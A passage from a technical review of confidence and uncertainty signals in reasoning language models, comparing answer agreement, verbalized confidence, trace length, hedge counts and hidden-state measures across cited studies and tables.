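| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
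| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Agreement is the weaker of the two signals when each is used alone. With two samples, this is partly because agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, which sorts the questions into just two groups and leaves most comparisons tied. For a score with two values, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between how often right and wrong answers get the higher value. An AUROC of 0.706 therefore means that the two runs matched about 41 percentage points more often when the returned answer was right than when it was wrong. In the humanities group, the difference was about 27 points. A single extra run therefore provides a good deal of information, despite the ties.

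Verbalized confidence can rank the questions within each pile, which helps explain why the average does so well. In mathematics, the average reaches 0.842 with two samples. Del and colleagues report this as a gain of 12.9 points on the 100-point scale, but their baseline is verbalized confidence from one sample. Against verbalized confidence from two samples, the gain is 10.8 points in mathematics and about 4.5 in the other two domains. The average with two samples still beats either signal alone with eight in every domain.

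Del and colleagues varied the relative weight of agreement and verbalized confidence widely and found nearly the same AUROC until one signal dropped out of the score. With equal weights and two samples, matching answers add as much to the score as 50 extra points of verbalized confidence on a 100-point scale. If models rarely report confidence much below 50, almost every question with a match will rank above almost every question without one, and a moderately different weight won't change that order. The two signals also rank questions more alike as samples accumulate, so combining them helps less at eight samples than at two.

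Contrary to the domain averages, agreement beats verbalized confidence at eight samples in physics, engineering, law and the AIME mathematics competition. The scores are 0.668 to 0.594 in law and 0.900 to 0.817 on AIME. However, AIME has only 60 questions. Del and colleagues also found that a simpler request for confidence substantially improved the verbalized scores on AIME, so some of agreement's lead there comes from a poor prompt.

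One of their comparisons counts against agreement. They ran gpt-oss-20b with long and with short reasoning, using the same total number of tokens for each. Agreement was a markedly weaker signal of uncertainty with long reasoning in mathematics, physics and psychology. Each long trace uses as many tokens as several short runs, so there are fewer answers to compare. Long reasoning may also settle much of the variation before the answer appears, leaving less variation among the answers.

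### Learning agreement from pairs of answers

Sampling eight long traces for every question takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small predictor on a model's internal activations so that one run can replace many. The predictor learns from computed entropies, so training it still requires many samples per question, while Zollo and colleagues need only two. An earlier version of their work appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*.

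Suppose a model answers a question, and a fresh run would reach the same answer with probability 0.7. Estimating that probability would take dozens of runs. A single fresh run gives only a match (1) or a mismatch (0), but the result is 0.7 on average. Now suppose 200 questions have about the same value of some score, such as the model's average token probability. If one fresh run per question matches on 124 of them, the average agreement at that score is about 0.62, even though the agreement on each question is unknown. Zollo and colleagues therefore spread their samples over many questions instead of a few.

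Their method has two stages. First, a logistic regression uses the model's internal state at the last token of an answer to predict whether a fresh run will match. Second, isotonic regression rescales the prediction using matches on questions held out from the first stage. Suppose five answers to these questions have predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is a match. Confidence must never fall as the prediction rises, but the outcomes fall from 1 to 0 between 0.4 and 0.5. The procedure therefore assigns those two answers their mean outcome, so the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new answer receives the fitted value of the nearest old prediction, so the user gets a confidence from a single run.

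Zollo and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. Three of the models could not follow the answer format on the science and general-knowledge sets, which left 36 model-task pairs. For each pair, the researchers used 400 unlabeled questions for fitting and 600 labeled ones for testing.

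| Confidence score | Responses needed at use | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Verbalized confidence, from a separate request | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Predictor trained on matching pairs | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Same design, trained on correctness labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement across 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

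The predictor removes most of the calibration error without any correctness labels, but its ranking improves much less. In the table, the same design trained with correctness labels still reaches an AUROC of only 0.732, compared with 0.836 for 100 samples. This suggests that the ranking is limited mainly by how little information one response contains, which labels would not help much with. Using five responses per training question instead of two raises the label-free predictor's AUROC to 0.708, close to the labeled version.

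Labels matter more for calibration outside mathematics. The predictor's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on the question-answering tasks, where the labeled version had an ECE of 0.064. Agreement across 100 samples had an ECE of 0.144 on those tasks because the sampled answers agreed more than their accuracy justified, and a predictor trained on agreement learns the same overconfidence.

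Agreement did much better than verbalized confidence in these results, but Del and colleagues found the opposite on average. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this. They used different numbers of samples (100 against eight), asked for confidence differently, and used different answer formats (free answers against mostly multiple choice). If the scatter assumption is right, free answers should help agreement because they allow a wider range of wrong answers. The evidence for this is mixed. Among the free-answer tasks in Del and colleagues' study, agreement at two samples had an AUROC of 0.826 on AIME but only 0.633 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

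Zollo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the second stage. As the number of fitting questions n grows, the average gap between the reported confidence and the true agreement shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6) · √(log n), however bad the original score is. The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the fitting questions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound requires 64 times as many questions. With the 200 questions used in the second stage, the expression equals 0.95 before multiplication by an unspecified constant. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight at these sample sizes, so the measured errors are better evidence of the gap's size than the theorem is.

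The theorem also covers only agreement and does not bound the gap between agreement and accuracy, a limitation that Zollo and colleagues list.

### Certifying the majority answer

A small vote can pick the wrong winner by luck, just as a small poll can. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan calculate how many samples are enough to rule that out. They treat a model's final answers as draws from a fixed distribution whose most probable value is the mode, and they treat the majority answer as an estimate of it. If the runs are independent, there are k possible answers and the mode leads its nearest rival by a margin δ, then

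P(majority answer ≠ mode) ≤ (k − 1) · exp(−nδ² / 2)

after n samples. With five possible answers and a margin of 0.2, about 220 samples guarantee at most a 5% chance of error. With a margin of 0.4, 55 are enough.

Nobody knows the margin in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a rule for stopping during sampling. The rule works like a pair of running bets, one that the current leader is more probable than the runner-up and another that it is more probable than all the remaining answers together. Each match with the leader increases the stakes, and a vote for the opposing side reduces them. When both bets have multiplied their initial stake by 1/ε, sampling stops, and the chance of having certified something other than the mode is at most ε. If the two leading answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rule needs roughly

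2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε)

samples. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and an error level of 10%, that is about 92.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough samples make the majority vote "correct" with high probability, where "correct" means that the vote returns the mode, the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is false. A model that wrongly names Mercury as the hottest planet on every run has the largest possible margin. By their approximation, its answer would be certified at the 10% level after about five samples, sooner than the answer of a model that correctly counts the primes in six runs out of ten.

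Their training experiments are better evidence that agreement is linked to correctness. They trained models without labels, using rewards that favour a wider margin between the majority answer and its rival. The accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 47.1% to 84.5%. If majority answers were usually wrong, this training should have lowered accuracy. Their theory accounts for only part of the rise. In the theory, training makes the most probable answer more probable without changing which answer it is, so the accuracy of a large majority vote should not change, but with 100 samples it rose from 62.2% to 85.6%. Training on some problems may have improved the model's answers to others, or the model may simply have learned to present its answers in the required format.

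*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) extends certification to questions whose possible answers nobody can list beforehand. The user names an answer before sampling starts, and the method tests whether it is the model's single most probable answer. To certify the named answer, the method must show that it is more probable than both its closest observed rival and any answer that has not yet appeared. After 20 samples, at an overall error level of 5%, an unseen answer could still have a probability of about 0.24, so the samples must establish a higher probability than that for the named answer.

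Ota and colleagues state in their abstract that their method does not guarantee correctness. Their motivating example, however, is an emergency room, where a model's urgency score determines how soon a doctor sees each patient. A hospital could hold the rate of false certificates to 1% and still make patients wait too long, because the certificate limits only the chance of misidentifying the model's most frequent score, and that score can be wrong.

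## The case for signals in the reasoning trace

Measuring agreement between answers takes several complete runs, but a single trace may provide similar information if the model tries and discards candidate answers as it writes. A trace that alternates between Cambridge and London before ending in Cambridge is weaker evidence for Cambridge than one that includes no other city.

### Confidence after forced reasoning

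Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled how much DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote before it gave an answer and its confidence. They used 270 questions, about half on mathematics and most of the rest on facts. They shortened traces by closing them after a fixed number of tokens, and lengthened them by adding "Wait," where the model would have stopped and letting it continue.

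With no trace, the verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.80. The average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while the average for wrong answers fell to about 80%. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the better confidence could have been a by-product of better answers. But on factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% to 53%) and still raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, which counts against that explanation. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks, but it can bring up alternative answers.

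Semantic entropy over ten short answers without reasoning ranked answers better than verbalized confidence after a 200-token trace, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.72 over all the questions. The two methods used about the same number of tokens, but their scores refer to different answers. The majority of the ten short answers was right on 37% of questions, and the answer after the trace was right on 55%. On mathematics, verbalized confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy.

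Podolak and Verma then asked whether the uncertainty was visible in the text of the traces. They gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed every candidate answer it found and estimated the probability that DeepSeek would return each one. They used the entropy of these probabilities as an uncertainty score. For example, if GPT-4o-mini gives Cambridge 90% and London 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. On traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

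Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to write out the alternatives first. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the model does not report a useful confidence without a trace. The reader was about as good as DeepSeek at spotting errors, but it often ordered the questions differently, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned. In one trace printed in the paper, about the location of a museum, the model writes that it is "pretty confident". The reader may have relied on such remarks as much as on the discarded answers.

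### Trace length

An even simpler signal is the number of tokens in the trace, with shorter traces counting as more confident. Devic and colleagues tested it on six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight family. Four have 32 billion parameters (iw-SFT, OpenThinker2, Skywork-OR1 and R1-Distill) and two have 7 billion (Nemotron and OpenThinker3). Each model answered questions from ten datasets under three prompts that requested a confidence in different ways. Averaged over datasets and prompts, trace length and verbalized confidence had AUROCs within about 0.03 of each other for every model. The AUROC of trace length stayed about the same under a prompt that did not mention confidence.

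Length is much less useful in models without reasoning training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average AUROC was 0.558. On one trivia set, NonambigQA, its AUROC was 0.434, which means longer responses were more often right.

Trace length and verbalized confidence also work well together. Devic and colleagues rescale each to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a dataset, reverse the sign of length and add the two. An answer with a trace one standard deviation shorter than average and a confidence half a standard deviation below average scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of the 120 combinations of 32B model, dataset and prompt. It requires no labels, but it does require a batch of questions to compute the means and variances.

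### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues attribute the effect of length to forking tokens. These are tokens that tend to appear where probability is spread over many possible next tokens rather than concentrated on one. Common examples in reasoning models are "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". For each dataset, they found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted how often they occurred in each trace. The table shows the AUROC of these counts for OpenThinker2-32B.

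| Dataset | Trace length | Count of 50 forking tokens | Count of best single token | Best token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktexts | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.609 | considering |
| MediQ | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.675 | maybe |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.799 | Alternatively |
| MedMCQA | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.660 | maybe |
| MedQA | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.771 | maybe |
| MMLU | 0.787 | 0.805 | 0.786 | maybe |
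| SciQ | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.743 | Alternatively |
| SuperGPQA | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.619 | maybe |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.814 | maybe |
| NonambigQA | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.763 | maybe |
| Average | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.724 | |

Counting one word does almost as well as measuring the whole trace, which is striking even allowing for how Devic and colleagues chose the word. They picked whichever of the 50 tokens had the highest AUROC on each dataset, so the single-word column, unlike the 50-token count, depends on correctness labels.

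We can't tell from the table whether forks explain length or the reverse. A longer trace has more of most words, and the median rank correlation between length and the 50-token count is well above 0.8. Adding length to the count raises the average AUROC only from 0.738 to 0.739, so the two carry nearly the same information. Devic and colleagues also show that the count's AUROC rises towards that of trace length as they include more high-entropy tokens. We would expect some rise with any words, because a count of enough different words approaches the length of the text. In later tests, counts of hedging words largely measured length.

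### Difficulty and training as explanations

Trace length may predict correctness only because harder questions need more steps. To test this, Devic and colleagues ran OpenThinker2-32B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with existing difficulty ratings, each combined from several GPT-4o responses. Correct traces did get longer as the rating rose. But among problems with the same rating, length still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, even at the highest difficulty level they report. Length therefore provides information about correctness that GPT-4o's rating does not. That information could still reflect difficulty, since two problems that GPT-4o rates alike may differ greatly in difficulty for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other ratings might track length more closely.

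A second possible explanation is that length predicts errors only because training with GRPO made wrong answers longer. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, has the model answer a question several times, reinforces the answers that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a penalty of 1 comes to 0.001 per token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens but only 0.0001 per token in one of 10,000. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

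Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division by length. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal does not depend on the length bias. The gains are small, however, and TriviaQA alone accounts for nearly half of the improvement under Dr. GRPO. Verbalized confidence got worse under both methods, so reasoning training does not improve every signal of uncertainty. The larger models provide better evidence of a strong length signal, and one of them, Skywork-OR1, was also trained without the division by length.

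### Several traces of one question

Comparing traces of the same question removes difficulty more cleanly. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) generated 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, using 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average length from the trace's length and the question's average accuracy from the trace's score, then correlated the differences. If a question's traces average 10,000 characters, one of 7,000 counts as −3,000. The question's difficulty can't produce a correlation between these differences because it is the same for all 16 traces.

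Shorter traces were still more often correct in most of the models. Feng and colleagues also used a language model to label passages and measured how much of each trace reviews earlier work instead of advancing the solution. Accuracy was usually lower when the share of review was larger, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics.

The most consistent predictor was the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in a trace that are on branches the model later abandons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a graph of steps and marked the abandoned ones. Traces with a lower fraction were more accurate for all ten models and on both datasets. When Feng and colleagues generated 64 traces for each of 30 AIME problems and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random choice. They did not compare this with the majority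 answer of the 64 traces, which would have been a harder test.

They also argue that abandoned branches cause errors. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them just before or just after a failed branch, and had the model continue from the cut. Removing the last failed branch raised the share of right answers from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Part of this gain would appear even if the branches did no harm, because all of these traces were known to go wrong and cutting earlier discards more of a failed attempt. Replacing the branch with a short summary kept most of the gain in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which tested gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, accuracy was 28.1% with the branch, 29.5% with the summary and 36.4% with neither.

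### Hedges and checks

Length treats every word alike. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count only phrases that express doubt, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and phrases that announce a check, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". Their hedge-to-verify ratio for a trace T is

HVR(T) = h(T) / (v(T) + 1),

where h is the number of hedges and v the number of checks. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2. With five checks it would score 1, since the formula treats checking as a sign that the model has dealt with its doubts.

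Models use different phrases, so each needs its own word lists. Pandey and colleagues start with words for doubt (hedges) and for checking (checks) that several language models repeatedly propose. They then collect 90 traces from the model under test, without grading the answers, and extract phrases of one to three words that occur in at least nine traces. An embedding model, which represents text as a list of numbers, is used to compare each phrase with the starting words. Phrases much closer to the starting hedges than to the starting checks join the hedge list, and those much closer to the starting checks join the check list.

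The researchers tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to the right answer. Accuracy over all the traces was about 80%, so accuracy on the traces with hedges was about 75%. The absence of hedges is therefore a strong sign that an answer is correct, though a hedge is only weak evidence of an error.

The share of traces without hedges varies widely by model. It was 4.3% for Qwen3 4B and 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic returns only a summary of Claude's trace, which may omit hedges. Google also supplies summaries for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only seven traces without hedges. Three of those seven answers were marked wrong.

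Pandey and colleagues re-examined the 54 apparent errors in traces without hedges. They attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading and 16 to ambiguous questions, leaving eight real mistakes and a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. This correction can only raise the accuracy, because they did not check the 1,330 answers the key marked right. The same benchmark faults would also have made the traces with hedges look less accurate than they were.

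Adding the ratio to verbalized confidence, after rescaling both, gives a full ranking with an average AUROC of 0.790. The ratio alone had 0.751, verbalized confidence 0.745, and semantic entropy from ten samples 0.741. Multiple-choice questions limit how much wrong answers can vary, which may put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Devic and colleagues' sum of length and verbalized confidence reached 0.775 in the same test, and the difference between the two sums was not statistically significant.

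Feng and colleagues found that, for a fixed question, more review usually goes with more errors. This raises a doubt about the ratio's denominator, which counts checks in a trace's favour. Their definition of review also includes restating and undoing work, but a model may still check its work repeatedly because the work keeps going wrong.

### Doubt in the hidden state

A model's internal activations could contain signs of doubt that don't appear in its text. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) look for these signs without correctness labels. At each token and layer, the model has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. For any word in the vocabulary, averaging over many ordinary texts gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden state most raises that word's output score.

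Braun and colleagues collect words for doubt and for certainty from earlier word lists and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. In each category they average the directions of the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words. The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common and leaves a direction from certainty towards doubt. They then make the four directions perpendicular to one another.

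To score a trace, they take the hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning and measure how far it points in each of the four directions. They scale these four numbers so that their squares add up to 1. If the results are a₁ to a₄, the doubt score is

A = √( Σ ln²(1 + exp(2aᵢ)) ).

A state that points equally towards all four kinds of doubt has every aᵢ at 0.5, which gives an A of 2.63, while the opposite state gives 0.63. The final uncertainty score is A times the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the trace. Both factors can be computed from a single run, but only with access to the model's weights.

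This score averaged an AUROC of 0.711 across three open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks, compared with 0.686 for trace length, 0.673 for average entropy alone, and 0.678 for semantic entropy from ten samples. The next-best method, which runs the model five more times over each response, reached 0.696. The lead is modest, but the score, unlike trace length, keeps most of its signal when Braun and colleagues compare only outputs of similar length.

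Adding one of the four directions to the hidden states while the model read a question or reasoned about it could make the model hesitate even on simple questions. The directions therefore influence how the model expresses doubt, which a correlation with errors could not establish. The intervention doesn't show that the states arise when an answer is wrong. The evidence for that is the AUROC.

The four categories might also help decide whether to ask the user what they meant or look up a missing fact, which agreement does not settle. In a preliminary check, Braun and colleagues compared prompts that differed in only one kind of uncertainty. The resulting directions corresponded to fitting words, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. In their main benchmarks, however, they tested only the total score.

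### What correctness labels add

Other methods use the same information from the trace but learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat uncertainty as a curve over the trace. They compute three measures at every token, once for the next token and once for the eventual answer. They summarize each of the six resulting curves with five numbers: its average early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A classifier trained on correctness labels then uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

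Logistic regression, which needs labels, reached an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K's grade-school problems across five small models. Uncertainty generally fell more steeply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Self-certainty, a label-free score that measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, reached 0.491 to 0.728. Labels helped less for the two models trained to reason, adding 0.083 for DeepSeek's 1.5B model and nothing for Qwen3 0.6B. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, four of the five models stayed below 0.68.

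The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. Those 300 tokens could be most of the trace, since a grade-school problem may take only a few hundred to solve. The result therefore may not show that errors are visible before a model has explored many alternatives.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, ask the model for its answer a second time. They close the finished trace, add "The final answer is" and let the same model complete the sentence with its most probable tokens. The second answer matched the first on 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. This comparison uses no labels and requires only a few extra tokens.

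The gap between those percentages would give an AUROC of about 0.81, but AUROC computed within each combination of model and dataset averaged 0.751. Combining easy and hard datasets probably widens the gap. For example, Qwen3-8B got 31% of one set of science problems right, but its two answers matched 67% of the time. They must have matched on more than half of the incorrect traces, even if they matched on every correct one.

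Yu and colleagues' full method adds the probabilities of the second answer's tokens and an uncertainty profile of the trace, then uses correctness labels to weight them. On five mathematics benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.878 for agreement across eight samples, and the second answer added only about 2% to the running time. All eight samples gave the same answer in 7,485 cases, of which 243 were wrong. Agreement cannot rank answers within that group, but the re-asking scores could still rank right answers above wrong ones.

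In a control experiment, re-asking with the right trace and using both the match and the token probabilities gave a score of 0.834, compared with 0.734 with no trace and 0.681 with another question's trace. The question alone therefore provides much of the predictive power, but the trace clearly adds to it.

### Whether "wait" expresses doubt

One objection to these methods is that a model may write "wait" out of habit. Training rewards right answers, so a word that often comes before a useful correction may become more common even when nothing is in doubt. Devic and colleagues largely accept this. They define forking tokens by entropy and avoid calling such words hedges, because that risks treating the model as a person. Their argument requires only that the model could easily have written something else at a forking token. This is weaker than doubt about the answer, because a choice between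 "maybe" and "perhaps" also has high entropy but need not change the conclusion.

When Podolak and Verma extended a trace, they inserted the "Wait," themselves, so the word couldn't have been a sign of the model's doubt. Even so, the model's confidence was more informative after the extension, which suggests that the useful part is the text that the word prompts. Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction relies even less on particular words, because a branch counts as failed if the trace abandons it, whatever the wording. But the measure relies on another language model to read the trace correctly.

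The objection applies most strongly to Pandey and colleagues' ratio, because it depends entirely on wording. They chose word lists separately for each model, which accounts for differences in vocabulary, but they have not tested what happens when a prompt or further training changes a model's style. Training a model to stop hedging would move its traces into the group that was right 96% of the time, even if its answers did not improve.

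## The case that agreement shows concentration, not correctness

High answer agreement, like a reasoning trace without hedges, can make a model look more certain than its accuracy justifies. Anything that makes a model repeat an answer raises the agreement score, whether or not the answer is right. A user who sees the same wrong answer ten times will probably act on it, because they see no disagreement that would give them a reason to be careful.

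The case against agreement is that such errors are common and make up a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve. If they were rare, users could ignore them.

### Errors that repeat on every run

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They take a model's greedy answer, draw 15 more at temperature 0.5, and compare the meanings of all 16 with the two-way entailment test used for semantic entropy. If all 16 mean the same thing and are wrong, the error is self-consistent. Every other error is classed as inconsistent. The boundary depends on the number of samples. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all 15 samples only about 46% of the time, so the inconsistent group includes many errors that the model makes almost every time.

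Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

The researchers then tested how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from right answers. The table shows its AUROC.

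| Model | SciQ, self-consistent errors | SciQ, other errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, so its entropy is close to zero, which indicates maximum confidence. A correct answer can have similar or higher entropy, but hardly lower. The 0.46 for Llama3.1-8B therefore confirms that semantic entropy gives no warning of self-consistent errors, but it doesn't measure how well semantic entropy detects errors in general.

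Methods that do not compare answers also did worse on self-consistent errors, which the definition of these errors does not guarantee. For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.82 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states with correctness labels fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The hidden states therefore contain some sign of self-consistent errors, but a weaker one than for inconsistent errors.

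### Wrong answers with high agreement

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) points out that earlier studies showed that consistent errors exist but did not measure what share of all errors they make up. Ding's audit of the gpt-4.1 family allows a rough estimate. Its 53 participants collected 265,000 samples, grouped into 5,300 entries. Each entry contains the 50 answers that one participant collected from one model, using one question and one style of prompt.

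Ding compared agreement with the correctness of the majority answer in twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, and at most 0.38 on the four-option GPQA questions. In the next table, which covers GPQA, high agreement means 0.8 or more. The first two columns of figures are Ding's, and the last two are calculated from those and each model's overall accuracy.

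| Model | Entries with high agreement | Wrong when agreement is high | Wrong when agreement is lower | Share of all errors with high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 59% | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, repeated its answers most often but was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. Someone who double-checked only its low-agreement answers would miss about seven errors in ten. Agreement still carried some information, since 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 65% of the rest. The difference was much larger for gpt-4.1-mini with a prompt to reason step by step.

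Many of these errors recurred across different people's prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who tested gpt-4.1 found it confidently wrong, which Ding defines as agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of samples correct. The participants wrote their own prompts, but they were in the same course and may have shared code.

These are older models without reasoning training, and Ding does not claim that the results extend to reasoning models. Because the participants did not log which version of each model they used, Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions, with 20 samples each. The mean agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for gpt-4.1-mini, and both got 48% of the questions right. This confirms that gpt-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate, but the test was too small to show that its agreement predicts correctness less well.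 A few GPQA questions also appear ambiguous or mislabeled, and shuffling the answer options suggested that some of the agreement came from the order of the options.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

A comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually mixes the effect of reasoning with the effects of size and training data. Althoubi avoids this by using Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. At each of two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions have the same weights, prompt and sampling settings. Each version answered 1,171 questions eight times, as did four other models, for a total of 74,944 answers.

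Althoubi uses the eight answers to estimate the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers match. If a question has n wrong answers and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong. If five of those are the same, the index is (5 × 4) / (6 × 5) = 0.67. If the six fall into matching groups of 2, 2, 1 and 1, it is (2 + 2) / 30 = 0.13. The success rate is 2/8 in both cases, but in the first a wrong answer wins the vote five to two, and in the second three answers tie with two votes each.

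The table gives the average index for each benchmark and model size. AMC is an American mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. The last two columns include only questions on which the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning.

| Benchmark | Size | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | On, matched questions | Off, matched questions |
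|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.457 | 0.374 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.453 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.130 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | too few | too few |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.642 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 0.746 | 0.649 |
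| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 0.766 | 0.678 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning makes the model more accurate, so fewer questions have two or more errors, and those that do may be unusual. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such questions with reasoning and 117 without. The matched columns therefore use only the questions that appear in both groups, 21 in this case. On these the index was still higher with reasoning, as it was in all nine comparisons with enough questions to test. The median increase was 0.124, compared with 0.133 before matching.

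If reasoning made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten would favour reasoning about one time in a thousand. They aren't fully independent, because the two model sizes belong to one family and answered the same questions. Many of the individual comparisons are also imprecise, so Althoubi relies on their consistent direction. The 95% interval includes zero in four of the original ten and six of the matched nine. The other models mostly fit the pattern. When Althoubi paired each of the four reasoning models or settings with each of the four others, the reasoning one had the higher index in all 16 pairs on MATH-500 and in 14 of 16 on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

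Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halves the number of distinct answers to open-ended questions, but this is weaker evidence. On AIME, for example, the 8B model gave 292 distinct answers without reasoning and 143 with it. But its accuracy and response rates imply that its wrong answers also fell, from about 537 to about 144, so the number of distinct answers would have fallen even if the errors were just as scattered.

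Faulty answer keys could explain part of the increase in the collision index. If a key is wrong, a model that reasons well may reach the true answer in all eight runs and have all eight marked wrong, which gives an index of 1. Without reasoning, the same model might give a mix of answers, which would lower the index. Only 21 and 19 matched questions remained on MATH-500 for the two model sizes, so a few bad keys could affect the results on that benchmark.

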